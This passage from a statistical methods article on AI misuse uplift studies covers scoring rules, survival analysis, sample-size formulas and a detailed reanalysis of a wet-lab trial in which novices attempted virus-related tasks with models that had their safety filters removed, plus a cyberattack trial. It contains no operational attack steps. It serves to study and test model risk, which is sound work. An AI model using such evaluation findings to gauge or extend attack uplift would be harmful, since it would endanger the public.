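He also notes that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times if each task were an independent coin toss. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the AI arm happened to contain more skilled experts, it would tend to lead on every task even if the model made no difference. If scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the AI arm would lead on all five by chance about one time in six.

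*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study provides little evidence about current systems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, could consult several models, and mostly answered questions with known correct answers. Only 57 people took part, but ten of them answered many questions each, alternating between having models and not having them, so differences in ability between people largely cancelled out.

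### When a missed step forfeits later points

When scoring accuracy, OpenAI gave no points for more advanced steps if the participant had missed a preliminary step in the same category, because in reality the early failure would have prevented the later success. This brings the score closer to what an attacker could achieve, but it also pushes scores towards the bottom of the scale.

Imagine a plan with ten steps, each of which a participant in the control arm has an 80% chance of getting right, independently of the others. If every correct step earns a point, the average score is 8 and almost nobody scores below 3. If points stop at the first mistake, the average falls to 3.6 and about half the participants score below 3, including people who got nine steps right but missed the first. The rule also changes which kinds of help a study can detect:

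| Effect of the model | Participants per arm, one point per correct step | Participants per arm, points stop at first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Every step rises from 80% to 85% | 98 | 213 |
| Only the first step rises, from 80% to 100% | 651 | 218 |
| Only the last step rises, from 80% to 100% | 651 | About 260,000 |

When the model helps a little on every step, the forfeit rule more than doubles the required sample size, because one early mistake can lose the points for a lot of good work, which gives chance more influence on the score. When the model solves the first step, the rule makes the effect easier to detect, because everyone who gets past that step can then earn later points. Help with the last step has almost no effect on scores, because only 13% of participants get that far without a mistake.

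These figures would differ if the same careful people got most steps right, and the two scoring rules would give identical results if the steps were perfectly correlated. Even so, graders who apply the forfeit rule should also mark each step separately, so that the researchers can calculate the score both ways without recruiting anyone else.

### Whether partial progress counts

The main objection to rubric scores in misuse research is that partial progress is not harm. A plan that improves from 2 points to 4 still fails. OpenAI acknowledges that, in principle, only a score of 10 means a task was completed successfully. Walsh points out that even a perfect written answer is only information. An attacker would still have to do the laboratory work.

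The length of GPT-4's answers may also have inflated the completeness scores. OpenAI notes that people who search the internet don't always write down every relevant detail they find, so participants may have scored higher for taking fuller notes.

White and colleagues illustrate the statistical problem with a medical example, in which a scale runs from death or disability, through a hospital stay, to recovery at home. A treatment that prevents hospital stays but no deaths will improve the scores, and readers may wrongly conclude that it saves lives. The more finely a scale divides the mild outcomes, the more differences among them can outweigh differences in the serious outcomes.

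Defenders of partial credit reply that early steps are barriers too. Someone who cannot choose a workable approach will never reach the later steps, so a model that helps with that choice increases the number of people who might go on. Scoring each step separately also shows where the model helps. In OpenAI's study, students with GPT-4 reached the experts' baseline on magnification and formulation but not on every task. A developer can use these results to decide which answers to restrict. Marcus adds that a participant working alone for a few hours is a poor guide to what a group could do with months to correct its mistakes, so a plan that scores 6 in a study might later improve.

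This reply is convincing only where the early steps are the ones that stop people. OpenAI found that a quick internet search turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice for biological threats, and concluded that access to laboratories and practical expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck. If so, a model that speeds up the search for published methods removes no real barrier, however much it raises rubric scores. Laboratory studies that record progress step by step can show which steps stop people better than written plans can.

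Gupta and colleagues had experts rate each element of a plan and also estimate the probability that the whole plan would lead to a successful attack. This estimate can account for a fatal flaw in an otherwise good plan, and it doesn't require anyone to succeed. But nobody can check the estimates, and a plan rated at 40% is not necessarily twice as likely to work as one rated at 20%.

Showing that more people reach the top of a scale takes a larger sample than showing that scores improve overall. Suppose 4% of the control arm reaches the highest of five levels and the rest are spread evenly over the other four. With an odds ratio of 2.93, an analysis of the whole scale needs about 47 people per arm. The same odds ratio would raise the share at the top level from 4% to about 11%, and testing for that increase directly needs about 245 people per arm. A study with 47 per arm can show that the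 model improves people's plans in general, but it is too small to show that more people can produce a complete plan.

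## Time to completion as an endpoint

In the invented cell-culture study, only the number of days separated participant A, who needed 15, from participant B, who needed 34.

A difference in completion time can matter for misuse. A longer project costs more and gives suppliers, colleagues and police more chances to notice it. Speed also allows more attempts. Suppose an attacker has 60 days and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. If each attempt takes 30 days, the attacker can make two, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. If a model halves the time per attempt, the attacker can make four and the chance rises to 59%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

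A model that saves time only for people who would have succeeded anyway doesn't increase the number of people who can do the task, and an attacker without a deadline may not care about saving two weeks. A model can also improve work without saving time. In a study of four workplace tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute, participants with AI scored 25% more points on average, but the time they took did not differ significantly.

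### Participants who have not finished

Time is harder to analyse than a score because some participants never finish. Imagine a 40-day study with five people in each arm:

| Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|
| Finished on day 12 | Finished on day 10 |
| Left the study on day 15 | Finished on day 14 |
| Finished on day 20 | Finished on day 19 |
| Unfinished on day 40 | Finished on day 37 |
| Unfinished on day 40 | Unfinished on day 40 |

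Four of the ten times are censored, including that of the person who left on day 15. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because the model affects who finishes, and random assignment makes only the whole arms comparable. Finishers took 16 days on average in the control arm and 20 in the AI arm, so the model appears to slow people down. But on every day of the study, at least as many people had finished in the AI arm as in the control arm. The AI arm's average includes a slow worker who finished on day 37, while the control arm's slow workers never finished and are left out of its average.

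The Kaplan–Meier curve uses each participant's data for as long as that person is under observation. It shows the estimated share of an arm that is still unfinished on each day. The control arm's curve starts at 100% and drops to 80% on day 12, when one of five people finishes. By day 20 three people are still working, because one has finished and one has left. One of these three finishes, so the curve falls by a third, to 53%, and stays there. The AI arm's curve ends at 20%.

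This calculation assumes that people who leave would have finished at the same rate as those who stay. That is doubtful in an uplift study, where people may leave because they are stuck. Researchers can instead treat anyone who gives up as unfinished until the deadline, just as they can count dropouts as failures on a pass/fail endpoint. The control arm's curve would then end at 60%.

The log-rank test checks whether two such curves differ by more than chance would explain. For each completion, researchers calculate the probability that the finisher would come from the AI arm if everyone still working were equally likely to finish next. On day 20, two of the five people still working are in the AI arm, so the probability is 40%. Over all six completions, these probabilities add up to 2.8, which is the number of completions expected in the AI arm if the model had no effect. The AI arm actually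 had 4. With so few people, this difference is far from significant (the one-sided p-value is about 17%).

Researchers usually report the effect as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which people who are still working finish, and the hazard ratio is the AI arm's hazard divided by the control arm's. If the ratio is 2, a person still working in the AI arm is about twice as likely to finish on any given day as one in the control arm. A high ratio means uplift, whereas in medical trials the event is often death and a low ratio is better. A hazard ratio of 2 means that people take half as long only if the hazard stays constant over time.

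A single hazard ratio also assumes that the model's advantage is the same throughout the study, which may not hold if, for instance, a chatbot helps people get started but not with later problems. The restricted mean time avoids this assumption. It is the average time before people finish, counted up to a fixed limit, and it equals the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to that limit. In the example it is 29 days in the control arm and 24 in the AI arm, so the model saves an average of about five of the 40 days per person. Because the restricted mean time depends on the limit, studies with different deadlines are hard to compare.

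### Power depends on completions

In the early 1980s the biostatistician David Schoenfeld published a simple formula for the power of a log-rank test. For equal arms it is

completions needed ≈ 4(zα + zβ)² ÷ (ln HR)²

where HR is the hazard ratio, ln is the natural logarithm and zα and zβ are again 1.645 and 1.282. The result is the total number of completions in both arms together. For a hazard ratio of 2, the top of the fraction is 34.3 and the bottom is 0.48, so a study needs about 71 completions. It needs that many whether it enrols 80 people or 2,000.

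The number of people to recruit therefore depends on how many will finish. The next table assumes a hazard ratio of 2 throughout. The last column shows how many people the study would need if the researchers recorded only whether each person finished by the deadline.

| Control arm finishing | AI arm finishing | Participants per arm, using times | Participants per arm, using pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
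| 90% | 99% | 38 | 106 |
| 50% | 75% | 57 | 60 |
| 20% | 36% | 127 | 131 |
| 5% | 10% | 483 | 514 |

When nearly everyone finishes, using completion times cuts the required sample by almost two thirds. When half the control arm finishes, it reduces the sample by only three people per arm, and below that it makes practically no difference. If few people finish, nearly all the information is in who finished, and the exact day adds only the order in which they did. The gap in the bottom row arises almost entirely because the two formulas use different approximations.

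The planning example leads to the same conclusion. Success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% correspond to a hazard ratio of about 2.5. Detecting that ratio requires 41 completions, or about 70 people per arm, compared with 72 for the pass/fail analysis. Timing successes would have added even less power in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where successes were rarer than planned.

A longer deadline can sometimes replace extra recruits. If the completion hazard is constant and 20% of the control arm finishes by the original deadline, doubling the time raises that share to 36% and reduces the required sample size from 127 to 75 per arm. This works only if the remaining participants are slow, because those who are stuck won't finish even with extra weeks.

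### Completion times in a cyberattack trial

UK AISI commissioned a trial of simulated cyberattacks in which RAND measured participants' speed (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The 157 participants included novices and people with technical skills, and they worked between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The tasks formed three attack chains, which are sequences of steps that make up a complete operation.

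Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. Almost nobody in either arm finished the two harder chains, which left hardly any completion times to compare.

These ratios cover only people who finished, so they have the same weakness as the averages of 16 and 20 days above. On the easiest chain, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI. If the model caused that difference, the AI arm's finishers included people who would have failed without it, and they are probably slower than people who can finish alone. The ratio of 2.2 may then understate how much time the model saved. Including everyone and treating unfinished attempts as censored would remove this distortion, but the analysis would still have little power with so few completions.

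Aguirre and colleagues also found that uplift among novices was strongest on the first questions of a chain. When uplift varies like this, a single hazard ratio for the whole task can mislead. Refusals also slowed participants, which would not happen to an attacker with an unrestricted model. Half the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

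The trial is weak evidence about current systems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands by itself, completed each of the same challenges in under an hour. It needed simple instructions and some supervision when a process hung. The human participants had eight hours. This was not a randomised comparison, but it suggests that a new trial with agents would have many more completions in the AI arm. Researchers would hardly need to time them, because if all five people with an agent finished and none of five without one did, a one-sided Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.4%.

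### Times for tasks that people do finish

When nearly everyone completes the task, researchers can often analyse the times like any other measurement. They are usually skewed, because nobody can take less than zero hours but a few people take far longer than the rest. If five people need 2, 3, 3, 4 and 30 hours, the average is 8.4 hours, although four of them needed at most 4. In a small study, one very slow person can therefore decide the result.

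Taking logarithms reduces the influence of extreme values and turns ratios into differences. Halving the time then counts the same whether the task takes two hours or two weeks. The formula for average scores becomes

participants per arm ≈ 17.1 × (standard deviation of log times)² ÷ (ln of the ratio of times)²

If log completion time has a standard deviation of 0.8, a study needs about 23 people per arm to detect a 50% reduction in time, but 132 to detect a 25% reduction. This analysis compares typical times rather than total hours. If a model speeds up most people but leaves a few stuck for weeks, the average time may rise even though the average log time falls.

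A fixed session length makes differences in completion time look smaller. Suppose two tasks take 2 and 8 hours without AI and 1 and 4 hours with it, so AI halves the average time. If researchers stop every session at three hours and record three hours for unfinished work, the averages become 2.5 and 2 hours, and the saving appears to be 20% instead of 50%.

The measured time also depends on how good people want their work to be before they stop. In a writing task, one participant may submit a first draft as soon as it looks convincing, while another may use the time the model saved to polish theirs. This may be one reason why OpenAI found no time saving with GPT-4. Dividing points by minutes doesn't solve the problem. Participants with AI in the UK AISI study earned 61% more points per minute, but that measure gives the same score to someone who produces the same quality in half the time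 and someone who doubles the quality in the same time, and the two may pose very different risks.

Time to completion works better as an endpoint when researchers check that the task was completed correctly. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of how people repair insecure code, for example, gives participants 30 minutes per task and lets them run visible tests as often as they like. When they submit their final version, the system runs hidden tests, which expose repairs that only appear to work. The researchers record a timeout if a participant submits nothing. They can therefore distinguish a fast success from a fast failure, although the 30-minute limit still censors slow successes.

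### A significant saving with five participants

Some of the best evidence on how sensitive time can be as an endpoint comes from outside misuse research. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results by running the code behind a paper. The best agents now get nearly every task right, so accuracy no longer separates them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines other measures, including how much time an agent saves a person.

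Five of the co-authors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each worked on ten papers, five with an agent running GPT-5.4 and five without AI, for a total of 50 sessions. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without. The analysis used the logarithm of each session's length and adjusted for differences between people and between papers.

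Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long, with a two-sided p-value of 0.2%. With different people in each arm and a standard deviation of 1 for log times, a study would need about 31 people per arm to detect an effect this large. Nadgir and colleagues detected it with five people because everyone worked in both conditions on several papers, much as ten of the novices did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A misuse study can copy this design only if it has several separate tasks, since people will be faster the second time they complete the same task.

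Five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit, and none of the 25 with AI did. The analysis did not account for this censoring, so the true ratio is probably larger. If those five sessions would each have lasted six hours without the limit, the ratio would be roughly 2.4. Comparing only completion rates would have given a weaker result. Fisher's test on 20 of 25 against 25 of 25, treating the sessions as independent, gives a one-sided p-value of 2.5%.

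The finding is still less certain than its p-value suggests. The participants were co-authors, knew when they were using the agent and may have wanted it to do well. Some sessions also finished without succeeding. No attempt at one paper produced a usable result, and no attempt at another matched the published figure. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, a person started the agent and it did all the work from there. Session length therefore mostly measured how long the agent ran, and AI probably reduced human effort by much more than a factor of two.

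### Slower developers, and a follow-up that became hard to interpret

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the opposite with experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. Before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task, the developers listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take. Listing the tasks first fixed what counted as a task, and the predictions let the researchers adjust for difficulty.

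Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Asking participants whether a model made them faster is therefore no substitute for timing them, although the task times in this study were also self-reported. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Its width implies that the trial had 90% power to detect a saving of about 21% or more, so it would probably have detected the 24% saving the developers predicted.

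METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February report, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers returning from the first study (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it, which tended to be those on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

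A misuse study that assigns its own tasks avoids that kind of selection, but it could still have other problems that METR reports. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If people working without AI abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining times are too short on average, and the study underestimates the model's benefit. Developers who used agents worked on other things while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

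In a later survey by METR (May 2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first study had been.

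## A laboratory trial analysed with all three endpoints

Hong and colleagues, whose planning figures are used in the worked examples, recorded whether each participant succeeded, how far each one got and how long each success took. Their trial shows how much the choice of endpoint can change the result when the participants and AI models stay the same.

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. A co-author writes in a post for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

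### How the trial worked

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they attempted five tasks that model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Pipetting was a warm-up. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The fifth task was measuring an amount of RNA. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so nobody carried out a real workflow from start to finish.

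Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots before an independent statistician assigned them to an arm. The 76 people in the control arm had only the internet, with AI sites blocked. The 77 in the AI arm also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. GPT-5 was added in August. All these models are now more than a year old.

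The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI. The analysis included people who left early and counted any task they had not completed as a failure. Four people in the control arm admitted to using AI during the study, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

### Expected and actual success rates

To set the sample size, the researchers simulated the core tasks with assumed success rates, which turned out to be far too high for two of the three tasks:

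| Task | Control arm, planned | AI arm, planned | Control arm, observed | AI arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three (primary endpoint) | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planning figure for cell culture in the control arm was close to the actual result, although Hong and colleagues write that this task was much easier than they had expected. Cloning and virus production were much harder than planned. Only 12% of the control arm produced enough virus, even though the researchers had lowered the pass mark for that task to a fifth of its original value.

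The same few people tended to succeed at every task. Given the control arm's success rates, about one person would have completed all three tasks if success on each were independent, but five did. Without this clustering, the primary endpoint would have had almost no successes.

Outside forecasters also expected too much. The Forecasting Research Institute learned of the trial in August 2025, when it was already running, and surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions. The sample sizes below follow from them:

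| Who made the prediction | Control arm | AI arm | Odds ratio | Participants needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.9 | 72 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.7 | 115 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.2 | 278 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.6 | 385 |

The forecasters as a group expected nearly the same odds ratio as the planners, but they thought the tasks would be harder, and this alone raises the required sample by more than half. The superforecasters came closest to the actual results, and a trial planned on their figures would have needed almost four times as many people. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off, but there were only 17 of them, so the comparison between groups is uncertain. A survey like this costs little compared with the trial, so researchers would do well to run one before they fix the sample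 size.

### A primary endpoint with nine successes

Five of the 76 people in the control arm and four of the 77 in the AI arm completed all three core tasks, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). The researchers had switched to Fisher's exact test because successes were so rare, and it gave a one-sided p-value of 0.759.

With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm needed 13, or 17% of its participants, for a significant result. That is two and a half times the control arm's rate. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the comparison.

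The result still rules out large absolute gains. The trial was planned to detect a gain of 21.6 points, which is far outside the interval. Even the planning odds ratio of 2.93, applied to a control arm at 6.6%, would mean a gain of about 10.5 points, also outside the interval. But the data exclude much less on a ratio scale. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so a model that doubled novices' success from 4% to 8% would be consistent with both intervals. Whether the trial is reassuring depends partly on whether a reader worries about the number of extra people who succeed or the relative increase in the chance of success.

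Hong and colleagues calculate that, if the control arm's true success rate matched the observed one, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. These figures look too high, since a direct calculation for Fisher's exact test gives roughly 23% and 57%. The control arm's true rate is also uncertain, because five successes among 76 people are consistent with rates from about 3% to 14%.

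However, the trial was large enough to detect effects of a size that would matter for forecasts or policy. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 5% of the control arm and 25% of the AI arm succeeded. Under that assumption, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Detecting a difference between 5% and 25% takes only about 50 people per arm. The METR post gives 15 percentage points as an example of an uplift that would matter for policy, and detecting an increase of that size from 6.6% takes about 88 people per arm.

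When the forecasters learned the actual results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. They expected later models to help only a little more, predicting that 7% of the AI arm would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the control arm stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 700 people per arm to detect a rise to 11%.

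### Success and time for each task

Hong and colleagues also compared success rates and completion times on every task. In this table, "days saved" is the difference in restricted mean time, which counts unfinished work up to the end of the study:

| Task | Success, control arm | Success, AI arm | p-value, success | Days saved with AI | p-value, days saved | p-value, log-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
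| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 0.329 | 3.3 | 0.36 | 0.016 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.752 | −0.4 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.192 | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.290 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 | −0.1 | 0.88 | Not reported |

The p-values for success and the log-rank test are one-sided, while those for days saved match two-sided tests. When the AI arm was faster, halving the two-sided value makes it comparable to the others. The log-rank p-value for cloning seems to come from a test of whether the AI arm was slower. If so, the p-value for uplift would be about 0.68.

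In cell culture, 53 people in the AI arm and 42 in the control arm succeeded. This difference narrowly misses statistical significance, but both analyses of time are significant. The AI arm succeeded about six calendar days earlier on average (confidence interval 1 to 11 days), which is roughly four laboratory sessions. Participants with AI needed a median of three attempts, compared with four in the control arm.

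Analysing time to success usually adds little when around half the participants finish, but it helped here because the AI arm's lead was larger during the study than at the end. Assuming a constant hazard ratio, the final success rates imply a ratio of about 1.45, whereas the log-rank p-value corresponds to about 1.6. Part of the gain may also come from how the two analyses handle participants who left. The comparison of success rates counts them as failures, while the time analysis censors them on the day they left.

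The median completion time was 31 days with AI and 45 without. This 14-day gap is larger than the six-day difference in restricted mean time, but less reliable. Only just over half of the control arm succeeded, so its median comes late in the study, and with a few more failures the control arm would have had no median.

The two analyses of time give different results for pipetting. Half the AI arm had passed after about two days and half the control arm after about three. The log-rank test detects this difference because it depends on the order in which people finish. In the restricted mean, however, someone who never passed counts as 53 days and a typical success as two or three. About a fifth of participants never passed, and they contribute so much to the mean and its uncertainty that they obscure the difference among the rest. The AI arm probably was faster, but saving one day on a warm-up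 exercise hardly matters for a project that takes months.

For the core sequence, the restricted mean time was 51.9 days in the control arm and 52.0 in the AI arm, out of a possible 53. Nearly all participants had not finished when the study ended, so completion times added almost no information beyond the count of nine successes.

### Steps reached

Because few participants completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it, and recorded the furthest step each participant reached. This makes each task an ordinal scale. By Whitehead's formula, a pass/fail endpoint provides only about 17% of the information of an infinitely fine scale for the core sequence, compared with 71% for cell culture.

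A larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached each of the 22 steps except the completion of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the four before it, so an arm that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. The same people also did all the tasks, as in OpenAI's study.

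The researchers analysed each task with a Bayesian proportional-odds model. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. Here it gave the posterior probability that the odds ratio is above 1, meaning that AI helps people get further. This probability ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. Because the researchers assumed little about the effect beforehand, these values correspond roughly to one-sided p-values of 0.19 and 0.04. At the usual 5% threshold, the effect would be significant for at least one task but not for all four.

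Some of this progress may not bring participants closer to success. In cloning, they moved up a step when they requested materials, even the wrong ones. The AI arm made its first requests sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the co-author Joe Torres says that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

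Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding novices back. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might have a different result for cloning.

Hong and colleagues argue that early progress matters even without success, because people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but their cloning results don't support it. More people in the AI arm than in the control arm had at least one usable piece of assembled DNA (22 against 18), but fewer completed the task (12 against 14). The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the reversal.

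### Why the milestones added little

Before the trial, the researchers had also registered a milestone for each task, an intermediate result that would count as partial success. In principle, this is a simpler way to give credit for unfinished work. The table shows how many people reached each milestone and how many succeeded, with one-sided p-values in brackets:

| Task | Milestone, control arm and AI arm | Success, control arm and AI arm |
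|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 and 58 (0.099) | 42 and 53 (0.059) |
| Molecular cloning | 18 and 22 (0.307) | 14 and 12 (0.752) |
| Virus production | 10 and 10 (0.607) | 9 and 14 (0.192) |
| RNA measurement | 7 and 14 (0.084) | 5 and 8 (0.290) |

None of the milestone comparisons is significant. The milestones came so late in each task that most people who reached one went on to succeed. In cell culture, only 12 of 153 people reached the milestone without succeeding, so the two endpoints gave the same result for nearly everyone. In cloning and RNA measurement, most participants failed long before the milestone, so it could not distinguish those who had made a good start from those who had done nothing.

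In virus production, more people in the AI arm succeeded than reached the intermediate milestone. The two outcomes used different measurements, and the researchers had lowered the pass mark for success but not for the milestone, so the milestone had become harder to reach than success. For the analysis of steps, they used a much lower intermediate mark.

A milestone is most useful when it divides participants into groups of similar size. For cloning, such a milestone would have come much earlier in the task. The planners could not easily have known this, because they expected more than half of the control arm to complete cloning.

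### Planned and unplanned analyses

With this many analyses, readers can find a p-value to quote whether they expect uplift or doubt it, so it matters which comparisons the researchers chose in advance.

The researchers planned to analyse the primary endpoint, the success rates for the four tasks after pipetting, and the restricted mean times for those tasks and for the core sequence. They labelled the times exploratory, so the six days saved in cell culture came from a planned but exploratory comparison. The planned analyses did not include pipetting, the log-rank test or the steps reached, so the low log-rank p-value for pipetting came from an unplanned analysis. The researchers registered the full analysis plan after the trial had started, but before they learned who was in which arm.

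Hong and colleagues report 31 p-values for differences between the arms in success rates, times and milestones. Four are below 0.05, and one or two would be expected to fall that low by chance if AI made no difference. Three of the four concern cell culture and come from largely the same successes, so they aren't independent evidence. The researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks because they considered each task to reflect a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four planned tasks would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which the log-rank result for cell culture would only just meet.

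One of these four p-values comes from a separate analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture (p = 0.025). The analysis leaves out 25 people, only four of whom had succeeded at this task, so both success rates rise and the gap widens from 13.6 to 17.2 points. But people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which arm they were in, which could bias the comparison. The bias is probably small, since the analysis leaves out similar numbers from each arm, 13 from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm.

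The changes to the pass marks are a smaller worry, because the researchers made all of them without knowing who had used AI. On the second day, they introduced an easier pipetting standard so that more people could move on to the later tasks. They also relaxed one requirement for the cloning milestone before anyone had submitted a sample. These changes and the lower mark for virus production still make the results harder to compare with the original plan. Hong and colleagues do not report how many people would have met the original mark for virus production.

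The order of the tasks makes results for single tasks harder to interpret, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Among those who got that far, 9 of 42 (21%) in the control arm produced enough virus, compared with 14 of 53 (26%) in the AI arm. If AI had not helped with virus production itself, and only 21% of those 53 people had succeeded, the AI arm's overall success rate would still have been about 3 points higher than the control arm's. Nearly half of the observed 6.3-point gap could therefore come from help with cell culture.

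Comparing only the people who passed cell culture doesn't solve this problem, because AI may have changed who passed, just as it can change who finishes a task and so has a time to compare. Comparing the arms with everyone included is still fair, but it measures the effect of having AI throughout the study, not its effect on one task.

Completion times have a similar weakness, because participants worked on several tasks in parallel and chose how to divide their time. Someone who set cloning aside would finish cell culture sooner without being better at it. Hong and colleagues therefore treat the times as a measure of overall efficiency, not of speed at a particular task.

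After seeing the low success rates, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, although the AI arm had fewer successes than the control arm. This is because the model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so the better results in cell culture and virus production raise the estimate for the whole sequence. That assumption is reasonable for tasks that need similar skills, but it is least secure for cloning, where the AI models often gave wrong advice.

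## Floor effects: when almost nobody succeeds

In the laboratory trial, 62 of the 76 people in the control arm failed the cloning task. A few of them had assembled usable DNA and most had stopped long before that, but the pass/fail endpoint gave all 62 the same result. This is a floor effect, which occurs when many participants get the lowest possible score and the scale can't measure how their performance differed.

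When everyone scores zero, the test may be too hard to show differences in ability, or the participants may have no relevant ability to measure. If 50 schoolchildren all score zero on a hard algebra exam, an easier exam would spread out their scores, since some can solve simple equations and others cannot add fractions. But if 50 people who know no Finnish all score zero on translating a Finnish poem, they would also score zero on a children's story, because none of them has any relevant ability.

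To tell these situations apart, researchers have to ask whether an easier task or an earlier step would reveal differences among the participants in each arm. A chatbot might teach the would-be translators a few hundred words, too few to translate the poem but enough to make a measurable difference on the children's story.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, both arms scored zero on one coding task. On another task from the same set, the average score was 17% in the control arm and 78% in the AI arm, so the zeros do not show that the models were useless for this kind of work. Notes from two participants on the failed task suggest that the zeros may have hidden a difference between the arms. A participant without AI found web searches "completely ineffective" and watched a video course to learn basic terms, while a participant with AI did not feel particularly stuck at any point. This is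 weak evidence, because participants in both arms overestimated how well they were doing.

### Why low success rates reduce power

A given difference in percentage points becomes easier to detect as success rates approach zero, because a yes/no outcome varies less when nearly everyone fails. In the planning example, detecting a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4% takes 72 people per arm. Detecting the same gain of 21.6 points from 6.6% to 28.2% takes only about 49.

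Power falls near the floor because the same improvement in underlying performance produces a smaller difference in success rates. With an odds ratio of 2.93, a control arm at 6.6% corresponds to an AI arm at about 17%, a difference of about 10 points instead of the 21.6 in the planning example. The variance falls by about half, but the square of the difference falls by three quarters, so the study needs about 157 people per arm.

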